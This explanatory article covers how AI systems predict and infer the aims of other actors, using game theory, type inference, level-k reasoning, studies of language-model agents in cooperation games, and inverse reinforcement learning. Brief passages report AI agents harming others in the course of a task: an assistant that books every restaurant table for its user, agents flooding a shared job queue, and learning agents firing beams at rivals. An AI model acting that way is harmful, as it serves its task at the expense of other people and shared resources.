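# How an AI system can adapt its behaviour to the interests of other actors in a shared environment

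## Actors, interests and shared environments

An AI system that acts in the world usually shares it with people, organisations and other AI systems, each with its own aims. The system and these other actors partly determine what each other can achieve. Most of the tools for studying such situations come from game theory, which is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several programs at once by trial and error in a shared environment.

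In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind placed two learning agents in a small grid world called the Gathering game. An agent earned 1 point for each apple it picked, and the apple grew back after a set delay. Each agent could also fire a beam, which earned no points, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a set time. After 40 million steps of training, agents rarely fired the beam in worlds with plenty of apples and short removals, but fired it often in worlds with few apples and long removals. Firing helped an agent only because a removed rival could not pick apples. Where apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, even the agents that gave most weight to future reward avoided firing the beam.

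The result is old for the field, and the agents used tiny neural networks (two layers of 32 units), so it is weak evidence about how a current system would behave. This type of game is still in use, for example in *SocialJax* (2025), an evaluation suite for multi-agent learning that covers the same kind of dilemma.

### The parts of a shared environment

An actor is anything in the environment that pursues aims of its own, whether a person, an AI agent or an organisation. A co-player is an actor whose choices affect the system's results and whose own results the system affects in turn. The usual formal model of their meeting is the Markov game, or stochastic game. In the definition that Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give, it has these parts, besides a rule for where play starts:

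- a set of states: in Gathering, where the agents stand and face, which apples are ripe, and who is out of the game;
- a set of actions for each actor: in Gathering, four steps, two turns, the beam and standing still;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), the probability of each next state s′ when the actors choose actions a₁ and a₂ in state s;
- a reward function for each actor, which turns what happens into a payoff, a number that says how good it is for that actor.

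A policy, written π, is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation, possibly by giving each action a probability. The Gathering agents had to choose from a partial view, a window of 16 by 21 squares. An actor's long-run payoff is the expected sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

Vᵢ(π₁, π₂) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The difficulty is that both policies appear on the left. With a single actor, the model reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning and we can look for the best policy, but with two, we can only look for the best policy against a given co-player. A best response is the policy that gives an actor the highest return, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others, so no actor gains by changing its policy alone, but the outcome need not be good for any of them.

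The difficulty of the problem depends on how the agents' reward functions relate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's teaching unit *Mixed Motive Settings* distinguishes fully cooperative settings, where what is good for one agent is equally good for all, from fully competitive ones, where what is good for one agent is always bad for the others. Everything in between is mixed-motive, meaning that interests partly agree and partly conflict. Agents can want the same thing and still have conflicting interests. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) contrast two agents seeking a prize that only one can win with two teammates who win or lose it together, though even teammates may each want to score the winning point. They regard virtually all real strategic interactions of interest as mixed-motive.

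In a purely competitive two-player game, an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does, so a designer can build a strong player without studying its opponents. Mixed-motive and fully cooperative settings offer no such guarantee, because how well a policy does there depends on who the co-player is.

### The standard game

The smallest useful example of a mixed-motive setting is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Call the version with these payoffs the standard game (the system's payoff comes first in each cell):

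| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| System cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| System defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the co-player cooperates, the system gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the co-player defects, the system gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is therefore the best response either way, even when the system is unsure what the co-player will do. If the co-player cooperates with probability p, cooperation earns the system 2p on average and defection earns it 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, which is one point more for every p. The co-player has the same payoffs, so the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, where each gets 1, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Moving to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one actor better off and none worse off, but neither player can bring it about alone.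 Whatever the co-player does, the system's defection raises its own payoff by 1 and lowers the co-player's by 2.

A social dilemma is a situation in which each actor gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do so. Leibo and colleagues use a slightly wider test, which the standard Prisoner's Dilemma meets. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (2 against 1), cooperating alone (2 against 0) and an even chance of exploiting the other player or being exploited (2 against 1.5). Players must also have a motive to defect, either greed, where exploiting a cooperator is better than mutual cooperation (3 against 2), or fear, where mutual defection is better than being exploited (1 against 0). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives.

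Gathering has no built-in payoff table, so "Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" estimates one. It takes policies from the peaceful and harsh worlds, matches them against each other and averages the rewards. Where the averages formed a social dilemma, it was mostly a prisoner's dilemma. The fear motive arises because two aggressive agents alternately remove each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does.

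A two-by-two table leaves out a good deal, including how hard each course of action is to learn. In Wolfpack, the second game in the same paper, two agents chase prey and earn more if both are close by at the capture. Both Wolfpack and Gathering can produce prisoner's dilemma payoffs, yet larger networks made the agents more cooperative in Wolfpack, because the difficult skill there is hunting as a pair, and more aggressive in Gathering, because the difficult skill there is hitting a moving rival. The table also covers only a single round, while in repeated play an actor's choice can put its future payoffs at risk.

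Developers could try to escape the dilemma by building agents that always cooperate, but such an agent earns 0 in the table against every defector it meets. Although the Cooperative AI Foundation accepts that AI agents need not behave like selfish humans, it points to clear financial incentives to build agents that are strategic and hard to exploit.

### Behaviour, wishes, preferences and interests

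The standard game specifies every player's payoffs, but elsewhere a system has to work from what it can observe about the other actors. An actor's behaviour is what it does. Its stated wishes are what it says it wants, including any instructions it gives. Its preferences are how it ranks outcomes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes them as subjective comparative evaluations. Its interests are what makes things go well or badly for it. For example, a smoker may buy a packet every morning, say they plan to quit, prefer a cigarette to going without whenever the craving comes, and still have an interest in healthy lungs.

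Behaviour is a poor guide to preferences partly because other actors often set the options. Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* retells Tom Slee's example in which someone falls down a remote well and a friend offers to throw down a rope for $1,000,000. Paying shows that the victim would rather be poor than dead, but hardly that they like the bargain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest who politely declines an apple because it is the last piece of fruit, but would have taken it had there also been an orange. An observer who inferred her tastes from her choices alone would have to conclude that her liking for apples depends on whether an orange is available.

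*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) explains that many different reward functions make any given behaviour optimal. For example, a single defection in a game with unknown payoffs is equally consistent with greed and fear. Asking actors what they want helps, but their words can also mislead. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, but he did not want this to include his food.

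People's preferences can also differ from their interests. People may prefer things that harm them because they are addicted or lack information, and people who have had little may learn to want little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of a person who clicks on a link without benefiting from it or expressing any value by it. People also have preferences about justice and other people's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore doubts that one concept of preference can be closely tied to both choice and welfare.

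*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sensibly concludes that preferences are evidence of the values and reasons behind them, and can serve as proxies for values, but are not themselves the target. Common training methods blur this distinction. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, for treating a deep moral commitment and a passing taste alike.

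Aiming directly at interests risks paternalism, because somebody must decide what is good for another person. Gabriel thinks people disagree about this less than it seems, because most accept health, security, education and social ties as core interests. But he adds that having an interest in something does not entitle a person to it. Even if stealing is in my interest, I am still not allowed to steal.

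The word "interests" needs more care when applied to AI agents and organisations. An AI agent's interests may be the payoff function its designers chose, or the interests of its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Some philosophers hold that machines and institutions have no preferences in the mental sense, only behaviour that an observer can interpret as choice. A system can predict what such an actor will do without settling whether it has mental preferences. Whether the actor's interests deserve any weight is a separate question.

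### Coexistence, coordination, cooperation and obedience

Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's account of the experiment for general readers, wrote that agents with enough apples learn to "peacefully coexist". Coexistence means that neither actor ruins the other's pursuits. This modest condition allows each agent to take apples that the other could have had, but rules out using the beam. The boundary is a matter of degree, and the experimenters had to set it by hand. They counted a policy as cooperative if its beam use was below one threshold and as defecting if it was above another.

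Coordination means fitting one's choices to another actor's so that the two work together, as when everyone drives on the same side of the road. Hunting as a pair takes a lot of coordination, while picking apples peacefully takes almost none. Even actors with identical aims can fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model to pull right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull left, as in India. Together, the two models failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

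Cooperation is acting for a joint gain, often when a selfish action would benefit the agent more. The standard game cannot distinguish cooperation from coexistence, because the only move that spares the co-player also produces the joint gain. In the game Gathering, however, two agents can coexist at opposite ends of the map without doing anything for each other.

An obedient system does what one actor directs, which may harm other actors. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This serves the user well but leaves other diners without a table. Making every agent faithful to its own principal therefore does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge.

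### Why other actors are not scenery

The Gathering agents did not model each other at all. Each learned as if its rival were part of the landscape. If both agents see the full state, the world from agent 1's side follows the rule

P(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over the rival's actions a₂.

As long as π₂ is fixed, this is an ordinary one-agent environment, and ordinary learning methods suit it. When the rival learns, π₂ changes, P changes with it, and agent 1's past experience no longer matches the environment. This problem is called non-stationarity. Leibo and colleagues accepted it deliberately, to study how simple learners affect each other, and kept discarding old experience so that the agents could follow slow changes. Such an agent adapts to changes only after they happen and cannot foresee that its own conduct will cause them.

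Suppose a system playing the standard game has watched a co-player cooperate a hundred times and concludes that it always will. The system then expects to earn 3 points a round by defecting. If the co-player answers the first defection by defecting from then on, the system earns 3 + 9 × 1 = 12 points over ten rounds instead of the expected 30. Steady cooperation would have earned it 20. The system's record of the past was accurate, but its prediction left out the effect of its own move. Much more capable agents can make a similar mistake. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes language-model agents that flooded a shared job queue, in one run with 2.4 million requests, of which 117 went through.

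To adapt to other actors, an AI system can predict what they will do and infer what they want from what they do and say. Its designers can give other actors' payoffs some weight in its objective, or have it preserve the options others need even when it does not know their aims. The system can also make its cooperation depend on how another actor has behaved, choose actions to influence what that actor learns, or settle terms through bargaining, contracts, mediators and norms. When it acts for a principal, someone must also decide how much everyone else's interests count.

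## Predicting what other actors will do

A system can treat a co-player as a fixed part of the environment, as one of several known types, as an agent that also models the system, or as a learner that changes over time. Each model can describe more kinds of behaviour than the one before, but needs more data or computation.

### A fixed part of the environment

In the simplest model, the co-player draws its actions from a fixed but unknown distribution. A system that uses fictitious play, a classic learning rule from game theory, estimates this distribution by counting past moves. If the co-player cooperated in 70 of 100 rounds, the system expects it to cooperate with probability 0.7. In the standard game, the system defects whatever the estimate, even against a co-player that would return its cooperation.

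*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) uses the tiger game to show another drawback of treating other agents as noise. An agent faces two doors and gains 10 points for opening the one with a prize, but loses 100 for opening the one with a tiger. Listening for a growl loses 1 point and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Whenever this agent or a second one opens a door, the tiger's position is reset at random. An agent that treats the other as noise has to assume a constant chance that the tiger has moved, so it gives less weight to every growl it has heard. An agent with an explicit model of the other can estimate when a door has probably been opened, helped by a creak that it hears with 90% accuracy, and rely on the growls it has already heard until then.

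In robotics, the fixed model treats people as what Rother calls "dynamic obstacles" in *Implicitly Cooperative Agents through Impact-Aware Learning*. This is enough for a robot to avoid bumping into someone in a kitchen. But to hand over the salt when a person puts a pot of water on the stove, the robot needs some idea of what the person is doing.

### One of several known types

A type is a complete rule of behaviour that takes the history of play and gives a probability for each possible next action. Designers can write types by hand, generate them from the rules of the game or extract them from records of past play. The system starts with a prior belief P(θ) in each type θ and updates it by Bayes' rule after observing a history H:

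Pr(θ | H) = L(H | θ) · P(θ) / Σ L(H | θ′) · P(θ′), summed over all types θ′ on the list.

L(H | θ) is the likelihood, usually the product of the probabilities that type θ gave to each action the co-player took.

Suppose the co-player in the standard game is either a reciprocator or a constant defector, and the system starts with even odds. The reciprocator cooperates with probability 0.9 in the first round and whenever the system has just cooperated, but with probability 0.1 when the system has just defected. The constant defector cooperates with probability 0.1 whatever happens, perhaps by mistake. As long as the system itself cooperates, one observed cooperation raises its belief in the reciprocator to

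0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

A second cooperation raises the belief to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. If the co-player then defects, it drops back to 0.9, because each cooperation multiplies the odds by nine and each defection divides them by nine.

The belief matters because the system should act differently towards the two types. Cooperating loses the system 1 point now. If the co-player is a reciprocator, it also raises the chance that the co-player cooperates next round from 0.1 to 0.9. The co-player's cooperation gives the system 2 extra points whether the system defects (3 instead of 1) or cooperates (2 instead of 0), so the expected gain is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points. Against a constant defector, the gain is zero. If the system assigns probability b to the co-player being a reciprocator, and another round is coming, it should cooperate when 1.6b > 1, that is, when b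 > 0.625. At even odds, a system that looks only one round ahead should defect, but after seeing the co-player cooperate once, it should cooperate.

Looking further ahead can change which action is best. Defecting hides the co-player's type, because a reciprocator answering a defection behaves exactly like a constant defector. Cooperating at even odds loses 0.2 points on balance but makes the co-player's next move informative, and that information can easily gain more than 0.2 points in a long game. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) studies an algorithm that does this calculation. It expands a tree of possible futures, weights each branch by the current beliefs and the types' predictions, and picks the action with the highest expected total. The computation grows exponentially with the number of players, actions and states, so larger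 problems need approximations.

In experiments on 78 two-by-two games, an algorithm received ten possible types for its co-player, one of which was correct, and often identified the correct one within three to five rounds. Its prior beliefs about the types still affected payoffs much later, because different priors led to different opening moves, the co-player adapted to those moves, and the algorithm often did not plan far enough ahead to undo the effect.

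In these experiments, the list always includes the co-player's true type, but a designer cannot count on that. Bayes' rule only divides belief among the listed types, so the system can become almost certain of a wrong one. Suppose the real co-player cooperates for five rounds to build trust and then always defects. After the five cooperations, the odds in favour of the reciprocator are about 59,000 to 1 (9⁵). The system then cooperates through five defections, earning 0 each time, before the odds return to even and it stops cooperating.

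The system can also fail to recover from a wrong assumption about a co-player's type. Albrecht and colleagues describe a co-player that alternates left, right, left, right, while the system's task is to choose the same side. If the only type on the system's list alternates right, left, right, left, the system picks the wrong side in every round and always expects the next attempt to succeed. They suggest adding a general-purpose learner to the list, which eventually picks up the true pattern, and testing statistically during play whether the observed actions fit the assumed type. Both remedies take time, and a co-player that exploits trust only once may be gone before either works.

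### Joining partners without prior agreement

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines ad hoc teamwork as the problem of designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the idea to 2005. Agents that train together often settle on arbitrary conventions, such as always passing on the left, which fail with anyone outside the group. In ad hoc teamwork, the designer controls one agent and tests it with teammates it has never met.

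Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents*, apply type inference to an assistant that meets a new user after deployment. The assistant receives rewards during development, but afterwards it sees only what the user does. The user's type θ is a list of numbers that determines both the user's behaviour and the assistant's rewards, so similar types have similar numbers. They prove that an assistant with a fixed policy can do arbitrarily worse than one that knows the user's type, and offer two adaptive algorithms:

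- AdaptPool computes a best response to each of many sample types during development. After deployment, it repeatedly estimates the user's type and plays the stored policy for the nearest sample.
- AdaptDQN trains a single neural network that takes the estimated type as an extra input, so it does not have to store a separate policy for every sample and scales better to large problems.

The guarantee covers an assistant that plays the best response to an estimate at most ε away from the true type. Its expected total reward is at least the best achievable total minus

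εα · r / (1 − γ) + I · √(2βε) · r / (1 − γ)².

Here r is the largest possible reward per step, γ is the discount factor, α and β measure how sharply the rewards and the user's behaviour change with the type, and I, between 0 and 1, measures how much the user's actions affect what happens next. The loss shrinks to zero as the estimate improves. For AdaptPool, ε is the spacing of the sample types plus the error of the estimate, so a finer set of samples tightens the bound. But the bound is loose, because with the γ of 0.99 that Ghosh and colleagues used, the second term multiplies r by up to 10,000, while no policy can earn more than 100r in total. The bound is therefore informative only if the estimate is very accurate or the user has very little influence.

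They tested both algorithms in a gathering game on a five-by-five grid, where the assistant helped a user collect two kinds of fruit, each worth between −1 and +1, without getting in the user's way. In the worst case across 441 user types, both came much closer to the best achievable reward than fixed policies did. The best fixed policies avoided all the fruit, which was safe but didn't help users whose fruit was valuable. The type estimate was sometimes far off, usually because different types behaved identically, but the adaptive algorithms still did better than the fixed policies. The simulated users ignored the assistant and never changed their behaviour, which made its task easier.

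Results were more mixed in a broader comparison by *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, which tested algorithms in a foraging game, the cooking game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi. It divided each team's score by an estimate of the best score possible with that teammate, so that an agent was not penalised for having a weak partner. No algorithm was consistently best, and modelling the teammate helped mainly in tasks where teammates took on distinct roles. This makes sense, since identifying a partner is useful only when different partners require different actions. Ad hoc teamwork in this sense assumes that everyone shares one reward, so good results do not show that an agent can handle a co-player with a motive to exploit it.

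### A reasoner that models the system in turn

A co-player may choose its move by predicting the system's move. Level-k models describe this reasoning in steps. A level-0 player follows some simple rule without thinking about others. For k ≥ 1, a level-k player plays the best response to a level-(k − 1) player.

In the beauty contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players pick 50 on average, level 1 picks about 33, level 2 about 22, and deeper levels approach the Nash equilibrium of 0. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that people's first guesses in earlier experiments cluster near 37. If 37 is the average, the winning number is about 25, so a player that reasons all the way to 0 loses to one that stops after two steps. A player should therefore try to reason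 one level deeper than its co-player, which requires knowing how deeply the co-player reasons.

An opponent's moves do not always reveal its depth of reasoning. In the standard game, players at every level from 1 upwards defect. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, therefore built games in which players at each level, up to at least 9, choose a different action. In one, two players each choose a number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points, plus 24 if their number is exactly 2 below the other's, or a smaller bonus if it is 1 below. A level-0 player chooses 70, a level-1 player 68, a level-2 player 66, and so on. Four language models played accurately when the prompt described the opponent's depth of reasoning. When they had to infer it from 30 of the opponent's past moves, their accuracy fell sharply, by amounts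 that varied between games. Most errors came from reasoning the wrong number of steps, and the models rarely miscalculated the best response to the move they expected.

Level-k models usually describe single moves. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi extend the idea to long interactions with hidden information. They start from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent cannot see the full state and acts on its beliefs about it. In an interactive POMDP, the agent also has beliefs about the co-player's model, which can include the co-player's goals and its beliefs about the agent. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents' actions as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of the co-player, a level-2 agent also has beliefs about level-1 models, and so on.

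In the two-player tiger game, for instance, a level-1 agent estimates what the other agent has heard to predict whether that agent is about to open a door. After each step, the level-1 agent has to update its beliefs about where the tiger is, what the other agent observed and how that observation changed the other agent's beliefs.

If the agent considers M models of the co-player at every level, solving a level-l problem requires solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 10 POMDPs for level 1, 100 for level 2 and 1,000 for level 3, and even one can be very hard to solve. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the computation by tracking a random sample of the possible nested beliefs, but the agent still has to compare just as many plans. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) points out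 that the computation for another approximation grows exponentially with how far ahead the co-player plans.

No amount of computing power removes the regress entirely. An optimal agent would have to model the co-player's model of the agent's model of the co-player, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this to the halting problem, in which no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. In practice, designers pick a finite number of levels and accept that a co-player who reasons more deeply may outwit the system. This is less of a problem against people, since the beauty contest suggests that they usually reason only one or two steps.

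### A learner that changes over time

The models so far can describe a co-player that responds to events, but they mostly assume that its rule for responding stays the same. When the rule changes, the standard Bayesian update can fail badly. In the earlier example, a system that has seen a hundred cooperations needs a hundred defections to return to even odds. If each type rules out some actions, a single switch can reduce every type's probability to zero and leave the belief undefined. Albrecht and colleagues examine an alternative that adds the probabilities of the observed actions instead of multiplying them. This handles switches, but it can mislead when types overlap. If the co-player always plays A and the other candidate type plays A half the time, confidence in the correct type settles at only two-thirds.

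The system's model can also allow for the co-player changing strategy. Suppose it assumes a 5% chance each round that the co-player switches between reciprocator and constant defector. The system's confidence that the co-player is a reciprocator then never rises above about 0.99, however long the co-player cooperates. It falls to about 0.65 after one defection and about 0.16 after a second. False alarms become more common, because a reciprocator that defects by mistake twice in a row now looks like a constant defector.

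A fixed switching rate doesn't account for why a co-player changes. A learning co-player changes in response to what it experiences, including the system's moves. Accurate prediction therefore requires a model of how the co-player learns, which the system can also use to choose actions that steer that learning. Some agents instead train against many different co-players until they can recognise and adapt to a new one within a single episode.

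### Whether language-model agents adjust to co-players

Language models can often describe what another actor believes or wants, but acting on that description is a separate skill. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents in a shared simulated physical environment, distinguishes reporting a partner's mental state from using it. It describes agents that keep a partner waiting for information or repeat what the partner already knows. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 models that process images and text, with 200 trials each, and found that instructing them to reason about others to a specific depth did not reliably make their actions match that depth. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an agent may explain a person's intentions plausibly but fail to revise the explanation when new evidence arrives.

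Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested adjustment more directly in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using 3,950 games with five models. Six players start with 40 units each. The game lasts ten rounds, and every round a player can add nothing, 2 units or 4 units to a common pool. The players keep what they have left if their contributions total at least 120 units by the end. Otherwise, they lose everything with probability p. The fair share is 20 units per player. The group does best by contributing nothing when p is below one half, and by reaching exactly 120 when p is above it.

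When six copies of the same model played together, four of the five models contributed about the fair share at every positive risk level. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, although this could not help anyone. The experimenters then told the models, in neutral wording, that only their own final payoff mattered. This instruction nearly eliminated zero-risk contributions by two of the four and greatly reduced them for a third. Neutral wording alone had little effect. Three models mostly answered correctly when asked which strategy paid more at a given risk, but contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk.

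In other games, one model played with five scripted partners. Even a system that does not know its partners should stop contributing once the pool is full or can no longer be filled. The table shows how much each player contributed on average, out of 40, when contributing could not benefit that player.

| Model | No risk | No risk, told only own payoff matters | Outcome settled, partners always give 0 | Outcome settled, partners always give 4 |
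|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

The models played only 186 of the 1,000 scripted games optimally, and in all of those the optimal contribution happened to be the fair share. But the paper's title is slightly overstated, because four models did respond to their partners, although they largely ignored risk. Across games with fixed-amount partners, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in these models' contributions, whereas risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. For a player that always chose the best response, risk would have explained half of the variation.

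A fixed habit can fail with an unfamiliar partner. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed exactly the fair share and always reached the target when playing with copies of itself. Qwen3-235B usually contributed nothing in the last round. When one Qwen player was grouped with five Gemini players, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

Some of this may have other explanations. A very risk-averse player might reasonably pay the fair share even at low risk, and because the prompt did not show the running total, some late contributions may have been arithmetic mistakes. Huynh and colleagues chose models that a company might deploy in large numbers, two of them without a reasoning mode, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems. Teo found similarly rigid play in a repeated game, where people's contributions fell over time and the models' stayed flat or rose, but all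 of those models were from the much older Qwen 2.5 family.

Anthropic tested whether newer models can identify an unreliable informant. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable. The experimenters compared the listener's choices with two policies, one that trusted every report and one that ignored the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it. When the lying rate was higher, accuracy on the routing task fell as low as 0.62 for Anthropic's Sonnet models, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally came closer to the policy that identified the liar.

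This is type inference in which the list of possible types omits "liar" unless the listener thinks to add it. Anthropic concludes that all its models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but are not disposed to act on this without prompting. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found the same gap in Claude Opus 4.5. The model always spotted a fabricated statistic when it examined the statistic alone, but in a group discussion the fabrication shifted its estimate as much as a valid statistic did.

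Making agents generally more suspicious would not solve the problem. In another Anthropic experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split among individual members. To choose correctly, the group had to take a lone dissenter seriously. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

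## Working out what other actors want

A system can predict an actor's behaviour perfectly and still not know what would harm that actor. Suppose a household assistant correctly predicts that a resident will drink coffee every morning. The resident may enjoy coffee, or may want to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. The prediction is the same either way, but the assistant should make the coffee in the first case and help the resident cut down in the second. The example comes from a comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post that compares preferences with physics. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, an engineer can use either. But a system may do serious harm if it acts on the wrong account of a person's preferences, even when both accounts make the same predictions.

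### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) treats the case in which the observed behaviour is optimal. Since people make mistakes, later methods usually assume that they are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that someone with reward function r chooses option c as

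P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), summed over all the options c′.

The number β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best option. The inference then takes four steps:

1. List the options the person could have chosen.
2. List candidate reward functions and give each a prior probability.
3. Use the formula to work out how likely each candidate made the observed choice.
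4. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, as in type inference, but with reward functions in place of types.

Suppose a system sees someone walk round a garden instead of through it. The way round takes three minutes, the path through takes one, and the walker loses 1 point per minute. The walker may value the garden or may fear its owner, and in either case they lose 4 points if they go through. They may not know about the path, or they may know about it and care only about time. The table uses equal priors and β = 1.

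| Explanation | Payoff for going round | Payoff for going through | Chance of going round | Belief after one walk | Belief after ten walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values the garden | −3 | −5 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Fears the owner | −3 | −5 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Doesn't know the path | −3 | not an option | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Cares only about time | −3 | −1 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Observing one walk nearly rules out the explanation that the walker knows the path and cares only about time. The remaining explanations call for different behaviour from a delivery robot. If the walker values the garden, the robot should stay off the flower beds. If the walker fears the owner, the robot could ask the owner for permission on the walker's behalf. If the walker doesn't know the path, the robot could point it out.

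Ten walks without using the path seem to suggest that the walker doesn't know about it, but this depends on β, the assumed consistency of the walker's choices. A noisy chooser who knew the path would probably have used it by mistake at least once in ten walks. With β = 3, such mistakes are so rare that the three remaining explanations each keep a probability of about a third.

The options a person was choosing among matter just as much. Jeon and colleagues warn that a system usually has to guess them, and a wrong guess can lead it to misjudge what the person wants. A system that assumed everyone knew the path would not consider that the walker might be unaware of it, and would conclude that the walker loves gardens or fears their owners. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines language models with this kind of Bayesian calculation.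 Its test agent walks towards one of several restaurants, and the experimenters vary which ones are open. Choosing a restaurant when its rival is closed reveals little about the agent's tastes.

### Why behaviour is not enough

Some of the ambiguity doesn't affect which outcomes the walker prefers. Adding the same constant to every payoff leaves the walker's behaviour unchanged, and so does doubling every payoff while halving β. But because the scale of the payoffs is unknown, they are hard to compare between actors.

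Watching the actor in new situations can remove other ambiguities. Someone who walks round a garden while its owner is at home might value the garden or fear the owner. When the owner goes on holiday, someone who feared the owner will probably take the path through the garden, while someone who values the garden will probably still go round.

A deeper ambiguity remains however much a system observes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) suppose that a system knows a person's policy π, which is exactly what the person would do in every situation. They explain π using a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π.

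"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any policy a person follows and any reward function, some planner (a mapping from reward functions to policies) produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner outputs the same policy whatever the reward. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any preferences, given a suitable theory of the person's irrationality. The system also cannot remove the risk by acting cautiously, because whatever policy it adopts, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half as large as the worst loss any policy could produce under any reward function.

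A natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. For the garden walker, they include these:

- The walker wants nothing at all, and their planner always sends them round the garden.
- The walker is perfectly rational and gets 1 point for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else.
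- The walker loses 1 point for doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst option available.

An implausible explanation of an actor's behaviour may need only a description of that behaviour and a few extra lines of code. A sensible explanation must also separate the actor's preferences from its biases, which are complicated. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible model of how people turn preferences into actions would have to include the size of every such effect.

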